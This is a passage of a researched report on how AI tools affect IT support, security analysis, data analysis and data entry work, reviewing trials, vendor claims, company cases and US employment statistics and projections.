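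The largest relative gain was in finding missing policies, where the average F1 score tripled from 0.15 to 0.46. That is still a poor score, and the relative gain was large because the administrators did so badly without help. The absolute gain of 0.31 was only slightly more than the 0.27 for adding new users. The tasks ranked differently by time saved, with 60% for merging policies and 31% for finding missing ones. This trial is therefore weaker evidence than the first that AI helps most with complex work.

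### Comparing times when accuracy differs

Someone who gives up on a hard question after two minutes is fast but hasn't done the work. If the group without the tool gives up more often, a plain comparison of times will make the tool look less useful than it is. Microsoft's researchers therefore estimated how long that group would have needed to reach the other group's accuracy. They first fitted a straight line to the results of the participants without the tool:

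T = a + b × A

where T is a participant's time, A is the score, and b is the extra time that goes with each extra point. They then put the average score of the group with the tool into this equation and compared the predicted time with the time that group actually took.

In the trial of the access-policy agent, administrators without the agent took 61.9 minutes on average and scored 1.80 out of 4. Those with it took 40.4 minutes, 35% less, and scored 2.66. The published time saving of 43% implies that administrators without the agent would have needed about 71 minutes to score 2.66.

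This method is weak because the line compares different people, not the same person working for a longer or shorter time. A slow participant may be careful or may not know the subject. On the single-answer questions in the 2024 trial, participants without Copilot who took longer tended to score lower, so the equation predicted that they could match the Copilot group in less time than they had taken. This implausible prediction is one reason Copilot looks slow on those questions. The method also has to extend the line a long way when the tool raises scores as much as it did on the open-ended questions.

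Two tasks in the 2025 trial had answers that were either right or wrong. For these, the researchers compared only the times of people who answered correctly. Fewer people answered correctly without the agent, and those who did were presumably more skilled, so the agent may save more time than the comparison shows.

### Security analysts

Security analysts also troubleshoot, although an attacker may have caused the faults they investigate. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of Copilot on 147 security professionals and 149 novices. Participants investigated two staged attacks, one with ransomware and one with fraudulent e-mails. They answered questions about the attackers' code, the facts of the incident and the right response, and wrote a summary.

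On the questions, Copilot raised the professionals' average score by 7%, from 9.07 to 9.74 out of 15, and the novices' by 35%, from 7.15 to 9.67. Novices with Copilot did about as well as professionals who also had it. At equal accuracy, Copilot saved professionals 23% of their time and novices 26%. Professionals were slower with Copilot on the shortest task, choosing a response. Edelman and colleagues think this is because Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open.

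The summary scores are harder to interpret. A language model graded each summary by how many of 15 key facts it contained, and it was not told to look for false claims. Without Copilot, novices included 5.9 of the facts and professionals 4.7. The novices probably did not understand the attacks better, so the score may reflect a summary's length more than its writer's expertise. Microsoft's 2024 trial with administrators also used a language model to count key facts, so its large gains on open-ended questions warrant some caution.

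Participants in both experiments greatly overestimated how much time they had saved. The security novices estimated that Copilot had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it took only about five minutes longer, partly because many in that group gave up. In the administrator trial, Copilot saved about 18 minutes, but 42% of its users thought it had saved them more than 30. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them may therefore give figures that are far too high.

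Microsoft assigned Copilot to participants at random, but it chose the tasks. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks closely matched what Copilot can do and that real work will match it less well. Two further Microsoft studies looked at real companies. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) found that adopting Copilot was associated with a 30% fall in the average time to resolve security incidents. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) also found that adopters resolved conflicts between device policies faster. Neither study was randomised, and companies that bought Copilot early may also have been improving their security in other ways.

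### Technical support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI in support work, followed 5,172 human agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large business-software company. It found that agents resolved 15% more issues per hour once they had an AI assistant. The assistant, which used a version of GPT-3, suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Agents could edit or ignore its suggestions.

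The company introduced the assistant gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because it had a limited budget and few trainers. As a result, some members of a team had access months before others. The researchers compared the change in each agent's results after getting access with the change over the same period among agents still without it. The average estimated effect was 0.3 more resolved issues per hour. For example, an agent would show this effect by going from 2.0 to 2.5 issues per hour while colleagues without the assistant went from 2.0 to 2.2.

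This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial because managers decided which agents got access first. If they had picked agents who were already improving, the assistant's estimated effect would include that improvement. However, a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents gave similar results.

With the assistant, the least skilled and least experienced agents resolved about 30% more issues per hour. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The most experienced and skilled agents became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, which the most experienced and skilled agents did not need to learn.

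The time savings were smallest on the most common problems, such as payroll questions and account access, and largest on moderately rare ones. Even a new agent knows how to reset a password, so the assistant's suggestions add little. For very rare problems, the assistant had few examples to learn from.

A newer experiment found much smaller effects. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, studied 5,940 agents who handled refunds, exchanges and late deliveries by chat for the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. All had been in the job for less than a year. For four weeks in early 2024, Alibaba, which employs two of the researchers, gave a randomly chosen half of the agents an AI assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution.

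Access to the assistant reduced the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9%, or about three seconds, and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%, or about five seconds. Customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. On an average day, agents used the suggestions in only 29% of their chats. Ni and colleagues estimate that using them in every chat would shorten chats by 4.1%.

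The two studies' results probably differ more because of the work than because of the assistants. The software company's chats lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent much of that time on diagnosis. Alibaba's chats lasted less than eight minutes and followed standard procedures, and a chatbot had already dealt with some customers before they reached a person. Alibaba's agents might also have to wait for a seller's reply or for approval of a refund, which faster diagnosis does not speed up. A help desk that mostly resets passwords may therefore get results closer to Alibaba's, and one that supports complicated software may do better.

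Among Alibaba's best-rated agents, those with the assistant received lower customer ratings, and their customers contacted support again more often. These agents handled several chats at once and spent longer away from each chat when they used the assistant. Both support studies found some loss of quality among the best workers.

### Data analysis with a chatbot

In early 2024, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested whether its consultants could do a data scientist's work with ChatGPT. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report the results for 487 consultants in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*. More than 60% of the consultants had never written code or knew only the basics. One group received ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and a short training session in using it. The other group learned to use Google and programming help sites.

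Each consultant had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three. The coding task was to clean and combine two customer datasets and find the five customers with the highest average spending. The statistics task was to find faults in an analysis and interpret charts. In the prediction task, the consultants used past football results to work out how predictable each match was. The researchers designed all three so that GPT-4 would get them wrong without human help. They also gave the tasks to 44 of BCG's data scientists, who worked without AI.

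Consultants without ChatGPT scored 63 percentage points below the data scientists on coding, while those with it scored 14 points below. ChatGPT narrowed the gap on statistics from 32 points to 12. It helped less with prediction, where consultants had to choose a method themselves, and a large gap remained.

Afterwards, everyone answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. The consultants who had used it did no better than the others. The researchers conclude in Fortune (2024) that the tool had not "reskilled" these consultants. Consultants who had used ChatGPT were also more likely to believe that it could solve problems it couldn't.

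The experiment shows only that ChatGPT users learned no more than the comparison group, which had also spent hours on the tasks and may have learned something from them. A few hours is also a short time to learn data science. The technical-support study had evidence on learning over several months, because faults at the supplier occasionally cut off the assistant. During these outages, agents who had used it for about three months handled chats faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. The outages didn't happen at random, but the results suggest that people can learn from such a tool if they use it for long enough on the same kind of problem.

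About half of the 986 consultants assigned to the two groups did not finish, though dropout rates were similar in both. Most of the researchers worked for BCG, one worked for OpenAI, and BCG paid the lead author as a consultant. No randomised trial from 2026 seems to have repeated the experiment with newer models. Those models could probably do much more of the three tasks alone, so the consultant would mainly check their work.

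### Data entry

No published trial seems to have given document-reading software to randomly chosen data entry keyers. The closest recent experiment is *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), in which 13 clinical research coordinators copied information from the plans of medical trials into spreadsheets. Each worked on one plan with an empty spreadsheet and on another with a spreadsheet that AI had filled in, which they had to check and correct. With AI, the median time fell 40%, from 150 minutes to 90, and the average saving was 47 minutes.

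In the earlier invoice example, which used invented figures, checking took almost 90% less time than keying. The coordinators saved much less time, presumably because they had to find each item in a long technical document to check the AI's copy, whereas a clerk can see an invoice total at a glance. The time saved by automating data entry may therefore depend more on the length and difficulty of the documents than on the amount of typing. The 40% is also a rough estimate, because there were only 13 coordinators.

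### Who gains most, and on which tasks

AI helped most with open-ended questions in the first administrator trial and helped novices most in the support study. A possible explanation for both results is that the tool helps most when it supplies something the worker lacks. An experienced support agent already knows the usual fixes, but even an experienced administrator has to search yesterday's sign-in logs to know what is in them. In the support study, the assistant also saved each agent the most time on the problems that agent had seen least often, after adjusting for how common each problem was overall, which fits this explanation well.

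The evidence on novices is less consistent outside support work. In the first administrator trial, Copilot raised the scores of less experienced participants more, but it saved experienced participants more time on the device tasks (30% compared with 13%). Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the security analysts, novices gained far more accuracy than professionals but saved about the same share of time. An employer who wants fewer mistakes from new staff may therefore get more from these tools than one who wants experienced staff to work faster.

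These results are also getting old. The support study tested a tool from 2020, and the consultants and the Alibaba agents used their tools in early 2024. Newer models are much better, so the gains may now be larger, but some of the tested work may no longer need a person.

### From faster work to fewer workers

If every agent resolved 15% more support issues per hour, an employer could handle the same number of issues with about 13% fewer hours of work, but it would not necessarily employ 13% fewer agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages, total demand for labour or the skills of new hires at the company. They found that fewer agents quit after the assistant was introduced, mostly because of lower turnover among newer agents.

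Suppose a help desk has ten technicians who spend 40% of their time on tasks that a tool shortens by 30%. The tool saves 12% of their hours, or 1.2 jobs. But each technician saves only about an hour a day, so the employer can cut a job only by rearranging everyone else's work. If the number of tickets grows by 14%, or there was already a backlog of that size, all ten are still busy. If one technician leaves anyway, the employer may not hire a replacement, which eliminates a job without a layoff.

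Estimating the effect on jobs from a trial result requires knowing how much of the working week the tested tasks take up, whether the saving lasts in daily use, and how much time is spent correcting mistakes. It also requires knowing whether cheaper support brings in more requests and what the employer does with the saved hours. The trials described here cannot answer the last two questions, because researchers gave tools to individual workers and measured those workers' performance. A better experiment would give the tool to randomly chosen teams or offices and track ticket numbers, hiring, departures and pay for a year or more.

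The link to jobs is closer when a tool removes work entirely. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts e-mails employees have reported as suspicious. Most of these e-mails are harmless, and the agent closes those itself. In the trial, 167 security analysts each judged 25 e-mails, some of them with the agent's verdicts and explanations. Bono calculated that if the analysts had seen only the e-mails the agent considered malicious, they would have identified 6.5 times as many malicious e-mails per minute as analysts without the agent. About 83% of this gain came from skipping the harmless e-mails, and 17% from the agent's help in judging the rest.

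The figure of 6.5 assumes an agent that makes no mistakes, as was the case on the 93 e-mails in the test set. It falls to 3.1 if the agent misses one malicious e-mail in five and the queue contains more malicious e-mails. Because the agent would close the e-mails it missed before an analyst saw them, analysts would catch about 70% of all malicious e-mails, compared with 79% without the agent. The difference was no longer statistically significant after an adjustment for experience, but the trial was too small to rule out a real loss.

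Having people check the e-mails that the machine labelled safe would not help much, because seeing the label may make them worse at catching its mistakes. When the researchers deliberately labelled malicious e-mails as safe, analysts who saw the label missed 46% of them, compared with 17% for analysts who had no label.

Even this agent would not necessarily reduce the number of analysts. Bono argues that many companies may have put little effort into reported e-mails because an analyst found so few real threats per hour. The agent, Bono argues, makes the work worth doing. These companies might then assign more analyst time to it.

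## Company reports from help desks and back offices

Company reports can sometimes show what an employer does with the time AI saves, because they describe whole help desks and offices months or years after they adopted a new system. But most have no proper comparison group, and the companies that publish them usually sell the software they describe.

### Faster tickets or easier tickets

Fixify (2026), which sells help-desk automation, analysed more than 50,000 tickets from over 30 organisations across 14 months. The median time to resolve a ticket was 4.4 hours when AI did at least 75% of the work and 71 hours when people did nearly all of it. Fixify presents this as a sixteenfold gain in speed.

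The comparison is fair only if both groups had similar tickets, and they almost certainly did not. Linask reports in *What 50,000 Help Desk Tickets Reveal about the Next Big MSP Opportunity* that requests for access to an application made up 28% of tickets. Adding requests to change permissions and to close the accounts of departing staff brought the share to 40%. Software can complete all of these requests by changing a few entries in an account directory. Hardware faults and misbehaving applications are harder to automate, according to the trade publication Channel Dive, and they often take longer whoever handles them.

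Suppose an access request always takes four hours and a laptop repair always takes 70, with or without AI. If a company automates all its access requests and none of its repairs, its automated tickets will look more than 17 times as fast as the others, although automation has saved no time. AI probably does speed up access requests, since software does not leave them in a queue overnight. To measure the time saved, Fixify would have to compare automated access requests with those that people handled, and its announcement does not include that comparison.

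SolarWinds (2025), which sells service-desk software, used data from more than 2,000 service desks. It compared the same organisations before and after they switched on generative AI features, such as suggested replies and ticket summaries. Average resolution time fell from 27.42 hours to 22.55, or 17.8%. This gain is much smaller than Fixify's and more believable, because an organisation's mix of tickets probably changes little from one year to the next. But other things may have changed at the same time. Lauren Okruch, a marketing manager at SolarWinds, writes in ITSM.tools' *The 2025 State of ITSM Report* (2025) that many of the most efficient teams were probably using other automation features too.

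SolarWinds also advertises a larger gap of 30.5% between adopters and customers without the AI features, who averaged 32.46 hours. But the adopters were already five hours faster before they had AI, so about half of the gap is not due to AI.

SolarWinds' *Is GenAI really changing ITSM?* reports that the "top 10 adopters" cut their resolution time by 54%, from 50.98 hours to 23.30. These ten organisations started nearly twice as slow as the average adopter and ended slightly slower. They may simply have had a backlog to clear.

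SolarWinds calculates that a team with 5,000 incidents a year would save 24,350 hours of work, which Okruch values at $28 an hour, or more than $680,000 in total. This treats the time a ticket stays open as time somebody spends working on it, but a ticket that stays open overnight may need ten minutes of a technician's attention. If all 27.42 hours per ticket were work, the same team would have needed about 137,000 hours a year before AI, or nearly 70 full-time technicians to handle 20 incidents per working day.

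BizTech reports ServiceNow's claim that its AI agent resolves service-desk cases 99% faster than people. The same caution applies here, because an agent that starts at once will easily finish before a person who has a queue, even if the person needs only a few minutes for the fix.

### Where IBM's calls went

IBM reports the largest fall in support requests. Its employees contacted IT support by phone or chat more than a million times in 2021 and fewer than 100,000 times in 2025, according to *AskIT*, IBM's page about its AI assistant of the same name. IBM, which sells the software it used to build AskIT, says the assistant resolves 86% of issues without a person.

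AskIT did not exist for the first part of this period, so the results do not show that AI now solves nine-tenths of IBM's IT problems. The tool had been running for only four months when IBM's *Using AI to deliver a digital-first employee experience* appeared in October 2023.

IBM also had fewer employees to ask for help. About 90,000 people left in November 2021, when IBM spun off its infrastructure services business as Kyndryl. IBM had 282,100 employees at the end of that year and 264,300 at the end of 2025. If the help desk served all of the roughly 372,000 people IBM employed before the split, and each employee kept asking for help at the same rate, a million requests would have fallen to about 710,000, so the smaller workforce would explain less than a third of the fall.

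Some requests probably moved to another channel. IBM's support team was also receiving about 785,000 tickets a year in 2023. One stated purpose of AskIT was to reduce calls and chats and encourage employees to create tickets directly. A request that moves from the phone to a ticket no longer counts as a call but may still need a technician.

The tickets also fell, by more than 50%, according to *IBM as Client Zero* (2026), a Futurum Research study that IBM commissioned. So the missing calls cannot all have become tickets. The study does not give the starting number of tickets. If it was 785,000, there could still be nearly 400,000 a year, about four times the remaining calls and chats.

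Other requests may never have been made. IBM found that many employees wanted instructions rather than repairs, and that the existing help articles were scattered and hard to follow. It had specialists rewrite them, and AskIT now finds the right one. The company also reminds employees to restart or upgrade their machines before something breaks. Over several years it got rid of thousands of outside applications, according to Futurum Research, so employees no longer needed help with them. Better articles and fewer programs would have reduced calls even without an AI assistant.

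Finally, some employees may have given up. Futurum reports that 92% of AskIT sessions required no human help, but that figure might include sessions in which an employee closed the chat and asked a colleague. Neither company explains how it treats such cases. Satisfaction scores rose by 11.6 points after the launch, which suggests that employees did not usually give up, although those who did may be less likely to fill in a survey.

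The fall is too large for these other causes to explain all of it, and AskIT probably caused much of it. But IBM has not published how many technicians worked on its help desk before and after AskIT was introduced, or how many hours they worked. Employees who follow AskIT's instructions also do part of the technician's job themselves, and none of the published savings figures subtract the time they spend.

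### Why tickets are a poor measure of work

Suppose a help desk receives 1,000 tickets a month, of which 650 are simple and 350 are hard. The numbers are invented.

| Type of ticket | Tickets | Minutes each | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 650 | 10 | 108 |
| Hard | 350 | 60 | 350 |
| All | 1,000 | 27.5 on average | 458 |

If software resolves every simple ticket, it removes 65% of the tickets but only 108 of the 458 hours of work, or about 24%. A company that cut its support staff by 65% would have fewer than half the people it needed. The average time technicians spend on a ticket would also rise from 27.5 to 60 minutes, so a manager who watched only that average might think the technicians had become slower.

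Automation also creates some work. IT Brew's *How automation is impacting the help desk* describes a new type of ticket, opened when the automation breaks or cannot work out what to do. If 4% of the simple tickets come back this way and take an hour each, they add 26 hours of work and reduce the saving from 24% to 18%.

The 65% is close to what vendors advertise. Freshworks' *Powered by AI, IT service delivery hits all-time highs* claims that the company's AI agent keeps 65.7% of tickets from reaching a technician. Individual customers can see much lower rates. At Thumbtack, an online marketplace for home services, a virtual agent resolved 15% of tickets, according to Atlassian, which sells the agent. The whole system saved Thumbtack 180 hours a month, roughly the working time of one full-time employee.

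Real tickets are at least as uneven as the invented ones. HappySignals' *2025 Global IT Experience Benchmark Report* (2025) found that 13% of tickets accounted for 80% of the working time employees lost to IT problems. HappySignals sells software for measuring how employees experience IT, and its figure covers users' lost time, not technicians' labour. Still, a chatbot is unlikely to quickly fix the kind of fault that keeps an employee idle for two days.

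### Software robots at a phone company

Back offices were automating data entry long before language models. In *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2*, Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015) studied a British mobile operator that began using RPA in 2010. Blue Prism, which made the RPA software, sponsored the research.

O2 started by automating two frequent, simple processes: moving a customer's number to a new SIM card and applying a credit to an account. The robot had its own login and worked so fast that O2's security team looked for an intruder. By 2015, a team of three employees had automated 15 of O2's roughly 60 core processes. These accounted for about 35% of back-office transactions, or 400,000 to 500,000 a month.

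O2's outsourcing provider in India had 375 people on its back-office work in 2009 and about 250 in 2015. Lacity and colleagues estimate that without automation, business growth would have raised that to nearly 500. If so, automating 35% of transactions halved the need for staff. This is surprising because O2 mostly chose simple processes, which, like the simple tickets in the example above, should take less time than average.

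Part of the explanation is that O2 also abolished unnecessary work, such as checking hundreds of thousands of orders to find perhaps one that had not gone out. Removing and simplifying such processes cut staff by 10%. The 500 is only an estimate of what would have happened, so the fall from 375 to 250 is the safer figure, though it also includes the effect of these changes.

O2 automated a process only if doing so would save the work of at least three full-time employees. Many processes took less than half of one person's time, and the company left those to people. The rule made sense when somebody had to configure every step. An agent that needs only 15 minutes of written instructions, like the one Průcha and colleagues tested on invoices, could make much smaller jobs worth automating.

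The robots also made mistakes that a clerk would not. When O2 opened orders for a new iPhone, some customers ordered it several times. A person would probably have guessed that they wanted only one, but the robot shipped every phone ordered. O2 had to write extra rules to cover the judgments its clerks used to make.

### Document processing today

Companies publish less detail about their newer AI systems for documents. One of these, IBM's AskQ2C, processes invoices, tracks orders and helps collect payments. Futurum reports that AskQ2C reduced manual work but gives no figures for invoices, errors or staff. IBM's planning software has also reduced the manual gathering of data for forecasts, a part of data analysis, by an unstated amount.

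*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change in bookkeeping. Accountants in India increasingly use AI to read invoices, match them with bank records and prepare tax returns, while they mostly check and sign the results. Software vendors report large time savings, but Ravindran and colleagues found no independently audited figures. The O2 study is therefore still better evidence about staffing than these newer accounts, despite its age and its sponsor.

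### When too little work is left

Ravindran and colleagues argue that automating part of a job can eliminate it if the remaining tasks are too few or too irregular to fill somebody's week. Suppose software takes over 36 of a data entry clerk's 40 hours and leaves four hours of blurred scans and disputed bills. An employer with ten such clerks could give all the leftover work to one of them and cut the other nine jobs. An employer with a single clerk would probably give the four hours to the bookkeeper and cut the clerk's job.

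This is plausible, especially for keyers, who have little other work. But Ravindran and colleagues do not document an Indian employer where it happened, and they describe their examples as illustrative rather than representative. O2's many small processes are evidence that leftover work of this size exists, but not that anyone lost a job because of it.

The study reports that a human agent in an Indian call centre, who might handle password resets and similar routine calls, costs four to five times as much per minute as a voice AI system. Its own table does not support this. The table gives 8–20 rupees a minute for a person and 4–9 for a managed AI service, so the midpoints differ by a factor of about two. Only the most expensive person and the cheapest AI differ by a factor of five, and the cheapest person costs less than the most expensive AI. Ravindran and colleagues also cite a forecast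 by the research firm Gartner that by 2030 resolving a customer's problem with AI will cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore agents cost. A call centre that replaces its staff to save money could therefore lose those savings.

### Klarna's return to human agents

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, doing the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents. That figure came from Klarna and its supplier, OpenAI, and measures work rather than dismissals. By May 2025, according to Ravindran and colleagues, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski was saying that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and Klarna was recruiting human agents again.

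The new agents work remotely and flexibly, an arrangement Klarna compared to Uber's. They take disputes, complicated cases and customers who ask for a person, while the AI handles routine conversations. Klarna therefore reversed only part of its automation, and the jobs that came back may be less secure than the earlier ones. Klarna's example comes from customer service rather than an IT help desk, but the work is divided in the same way as in the ticket example. The AI handled most of Klarna's chats, but that share was a poor guide to how many people the company could do without.

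One case is not enough to establish how common such reversals are. Large cuts may not be the usual result of adopting AI. IT Brew reports that in a Gartner survey from late 2025, only about one in five customer service leaders had reduced the number of agents because of AI.

### What stops automation or makes it fail

Many failures begin with errors in the company's own records. A service desk usually keeps a database of devices and programs, who uses them, and how they connect. If an employee swapped laptops last year and nobody updated the entry, an agent may repair the wrong machine. Craig Mackereth of Rimini Street, which sells software support, warns in IT Brew that a company with outdated records can end up "doing the wrong thing faster."

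Records of past repairs can be just as incomplete. Noel Temena, who runs an IT training company, has seen technicians use AI to find and fix a fault, then write down only the fix so they can get to the next ticket. A technician or agent who later searches the old tickets will learn what worked but not how to recognise the problem.

Access rights limit what an agent can finish. Setting up a new employee may involve the personnel system, e-mail, payroll and a door pass. An agent that can reach only the e-mail system must leave the rest to a person, even if it interprets the whole request correctly. Chirag Mehta, the analyst BizTech interviewed, says autonomy works better when an agent can act in every system a request involves. But each extra permission increases the damage a mistake or an intruder can do.

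Intruders commonly get into a company by contacting its help desk and pretending to be an employee who is locked out. The hard part of automating password resets is therefore confirming who is asking. If the check relies on an employee number and a date of birth, an attacker who has found these will pass it, and could try an automated desk at any hour. A confirmation on the employee's registered phone is safer, but it doesn't help someone who has lost the phone. A cautious company will send those cases to a person, who can call the employee's manager, so some of the simplest repairs will still take up staff time.

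Some requests do not describe the problem clearly. "The system is slow" could refer to a laptop, the office network or the payroll program, and each has a different fix. An agent can ask a follow-up question or run a test, as a technician would, but it may instead assume the most common cause and close the ticket. If that assumption is wrong, the employee has to file another ticket, and the company's statistics can count two resolved tickets for one problem.

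### How many organisations use AI

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

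The share of employees who use AI can be so much higher than the share of businesses that do because a survey of businesses may count a five-person shop and IBM as one firm each. Some employees also use AI that their employer hasn't adopted. The two surveys count even occasional use, so someone who has a chatbot draft an e-mail every few months is counted the same way as a technician whose help desk has automated most of its tickets.

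The 16% who use AI every day are probably a better guide to how many jobs AI has changed a lot, although this figure leaves out people whose work an automated system takes over without their using it. Few employers can copy IBM's approach directly because, as Futurum points out, hardly any other organisation combines IBM's size with its own AI platform and its own consultants to redesign the work.

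## Employment, hiring and official projections

Government employment figures, unlike company reports, cover the whole economy. Among the occupations that do most of the work described here, data entry has lost by far the most jobs, most of them before employers had language models.

### How many people do the work

US employers had 376,970 data entry keyers in 2002, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*. The survey's 2005 edition reported 296,700, its 2011 edition 211,200, and its May 2021 edition 147,170. Employment had therefore fallen 61% before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Bureau's *Fastest declining occupations* gives a figure of 131,800 for 2025. On these figures, more than nine-tenths of the decline since 2002 had happened by May 2021.

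The decline has not clearly sped up since then. The number of keyers shrank by about 8% a year from 2002 to 2005, 5.5% a year from 2005 to 2011, and 3.6% a year from 2011 to 2020, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 151,520. From 2021 to 2025 it shrank by about 3–4% a year. This last rate is a range because the 2025 figure comes from a different series, which includes the self-employed and runs 3–5% higher for two other IT occupations. Language models may still have displaced some keyers, since the decline might otherwise have slowed further.

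The employer survey would also be slow to show a sudden change, because each estimate combines answers collected over three years. The figures for May 2025 include some answers from November 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were 154,230 keyers in May 2023, which is higher than the estimate for 2021, but the difference is small enough to be sampling error.

A separate household survey picks up changes sooner. It found 148,000 women working full time as keyers in 2021, 133,000 in 2022 and 127,000 in 2025, according to FRED's *Employed full time* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Fed's economic database. The biggest drop again came before ChatGPT could have had much effect. These figures are rough because the survey reaches few keyers and relies on people's descriptions of their own jobs.

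Employment rose in some of the other occupations and fell in others. The table's figures for May 2019, May 2022 and May 2024 come from the employer survey, and those for May 2025 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

| Occupation | 2019 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer user support specialists | 647,330 | 696,830 | 697,210 | 717,190 |
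| Network and systems administrators | 354,450 | 325,930 | 318,570 | 314,340 |
| Data scientists | no separate count | 159,630 | 233,440 | 262,440 |

The number of user support specialists grew by 11% in six years. About 20,000 of the new jobs came in the final year, when some companies already had AI on their help desks. The number of network administrators fell by 11%, but about 70% of that loss came before May 2022. This was probably partly because companies moved their servers to cloud providers and needed fewer people to run them.

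The combined number of database administrators and architects grew from 125,460 in 2019 to 137,130 in 2025. In the last year, the number of administrators, who keep databases running, fell by 4%. The number of architects, who design them, rose by 4%, although Anthropic thinks Claude can do large parts of an architect's work.

The number of data scientists grew by 64% in three years. Some of the growth may be statisticians being given new titles, since the number of statisticians fell from 39,090 in 2019 to 29,030 in 2025. But employers added about 103,000 data scientists after May 2022, far too many for new titles to explain all of the growth.

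In the year to May 2025, employment fell by 16% among computer programmers and by 4.8% among customer service representatives, the jobs with the highest observed exposure. Just below them in the ranking, it grew by 4.5% among market research analysts and by 6.3% among financial analysts, compared with 0.8% for all occupations. Programming jobs had already fallen by 45% between 2019 and 2024, and some of that work has probably moved to people with the title of software developer, whose number is still growing. Analyst jobs may have grown because cheaper analysis leads managers to ask for more of it, though the growth could also have nothing to do with AI.

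### What the government expects by 2035

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 98,200 data entry keyers in 2035, which is 25.5% fewer than in 2025 and the fourth-steepest fall of any occupation. Its *Occupations with the largest job declines* also lists projected declines in other jobs that involve data entry, of 15.9% for payroll clerks, 13.2% for bank tellers and 5.6% for bookkeeping clerks. Bookkeeping would lose 85,600 jobs, more than twice the loss among keyers, because it employs so many more people.

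The projected losses in troubleshooting are much smaller in percentage terms. The number of user support specialists is projected to fall by 3.5%, from 750,600 to 724,400, and the number of network administrators by 4.1%, from 323,600 to 310,400. Database administrators are on neither of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' lists of declining occupations, so the Bureau must expect them to lose less than 14% of their jobs, if any. Its *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that the number of data scientists will grow by 34.6%, mainly because companies will want them to develop and use AI.

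To make these projections, the Bureau estimates how many jobs each industry will have and what share of them each occupation will fill. Automation affects the projections mostly through that share. Suppose an industry has a million jobs and 0.5% of them are for keyers. If the Bureau expects the industry to grow by 5% and the keyers' share to drop to 0.35%, it projects that the number of keyers will fall by 26.5%, from 5,000 to 3,675.

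The Bureau is slow to adjust these shares for AI. Cunningham (2026) explains in *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon* that it first considers whether enough is known about the direction and size of the effect. The Bureau describes its adjustments as generally conservative and says it makes them when, for example, there is convincing evidence of a lasting structural change. The projections therefore don't show what would happen to support work if agents kept improving at the pace measured by METR's time horizons. The Bureau also advises readers to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of a change than to the exact figure.

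Employers can still hire many people in a shrinking occupation, because they need to replace workers who retire or move to other jobs. In the previous edition of the projections, the Bureau expected the number of user support specialists to fall by 4% over ten years but also expected 40,800 openings a year, according to O*NET OnLine's *California Employment Trends*.

### How good such projections have been

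According to Anthropic, the Bureau's past projections got the direction of change right but were little more accurate than extending earlier trends in a straight line. The projection for keyers looks like such an extension, since a fall of 25.5% in ten years is 2.9% a year, close to the pace since 2021.

For computer support, the direction has changed. The Bureau once expected the number of support specialists to grow by 10% between 2018 and 2028, according to Athens Tech's college page *Computer Support Specialist*. Two years later the forecast was 9% for 2020 to 2030, according to another college page, CCDC's *Today’s Job Outlook*. Employment grew by 3.7% between May 2019 and May 2025, about two-thirds of the pace that the first forecast implied. User support grew faster than that, but the number of network support specialists, whom the forecast also covered, fell by 21%.

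The latest two editions predict a decline instead. The earlier one projected that user support jobs would fall from 729,500 in 2024 to 702,500 in 2034, but the count rose to 750,600 in 2025. One year is a weak test of a ten-year projection, but the Bureau now expects more support specialists in 2035 than it previously expected for 2034.

Even the total number of jobs is hard to predict. In its projections for 2016 to 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected 167.6 million jobs by 2026. The economy already had 170.3 million in 2025, despite a pandemic that the bureau had not forecast.

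### The 18 "AI-exposed" occupations

In May 2026 several news outlets reported that jobs exposed to AI were disappearing. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) covered 18 occupations flagged by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, with about 10 million jobs in total. Their combined employment fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%.

The list in Gizmodo's *American Jobs with AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show* includes customer service representatives, paralegals, graphic designers and several kinds of secretary. It omits data entry keyers, user support specialists, network administrators, database administrators and data scientists, so the reported fall is not evidence about any of the three kinds of IT work.

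It is also weak evidence about AI in general, because the Bureau chose occupations in which it expected AI to save labour and left out exposed occupations that it expected AI to help. Without medical secretaries, whose jobs are growing with the health care industry, the group's employment falls 1.6% instead of 0.2%, but removing an occupation after seeing that it grew will always make the rest look worse. Most of the 1.6% fall comes from customer service representatives, who lost 130,180 jobs.

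### Fewer beginners in exposed jobs

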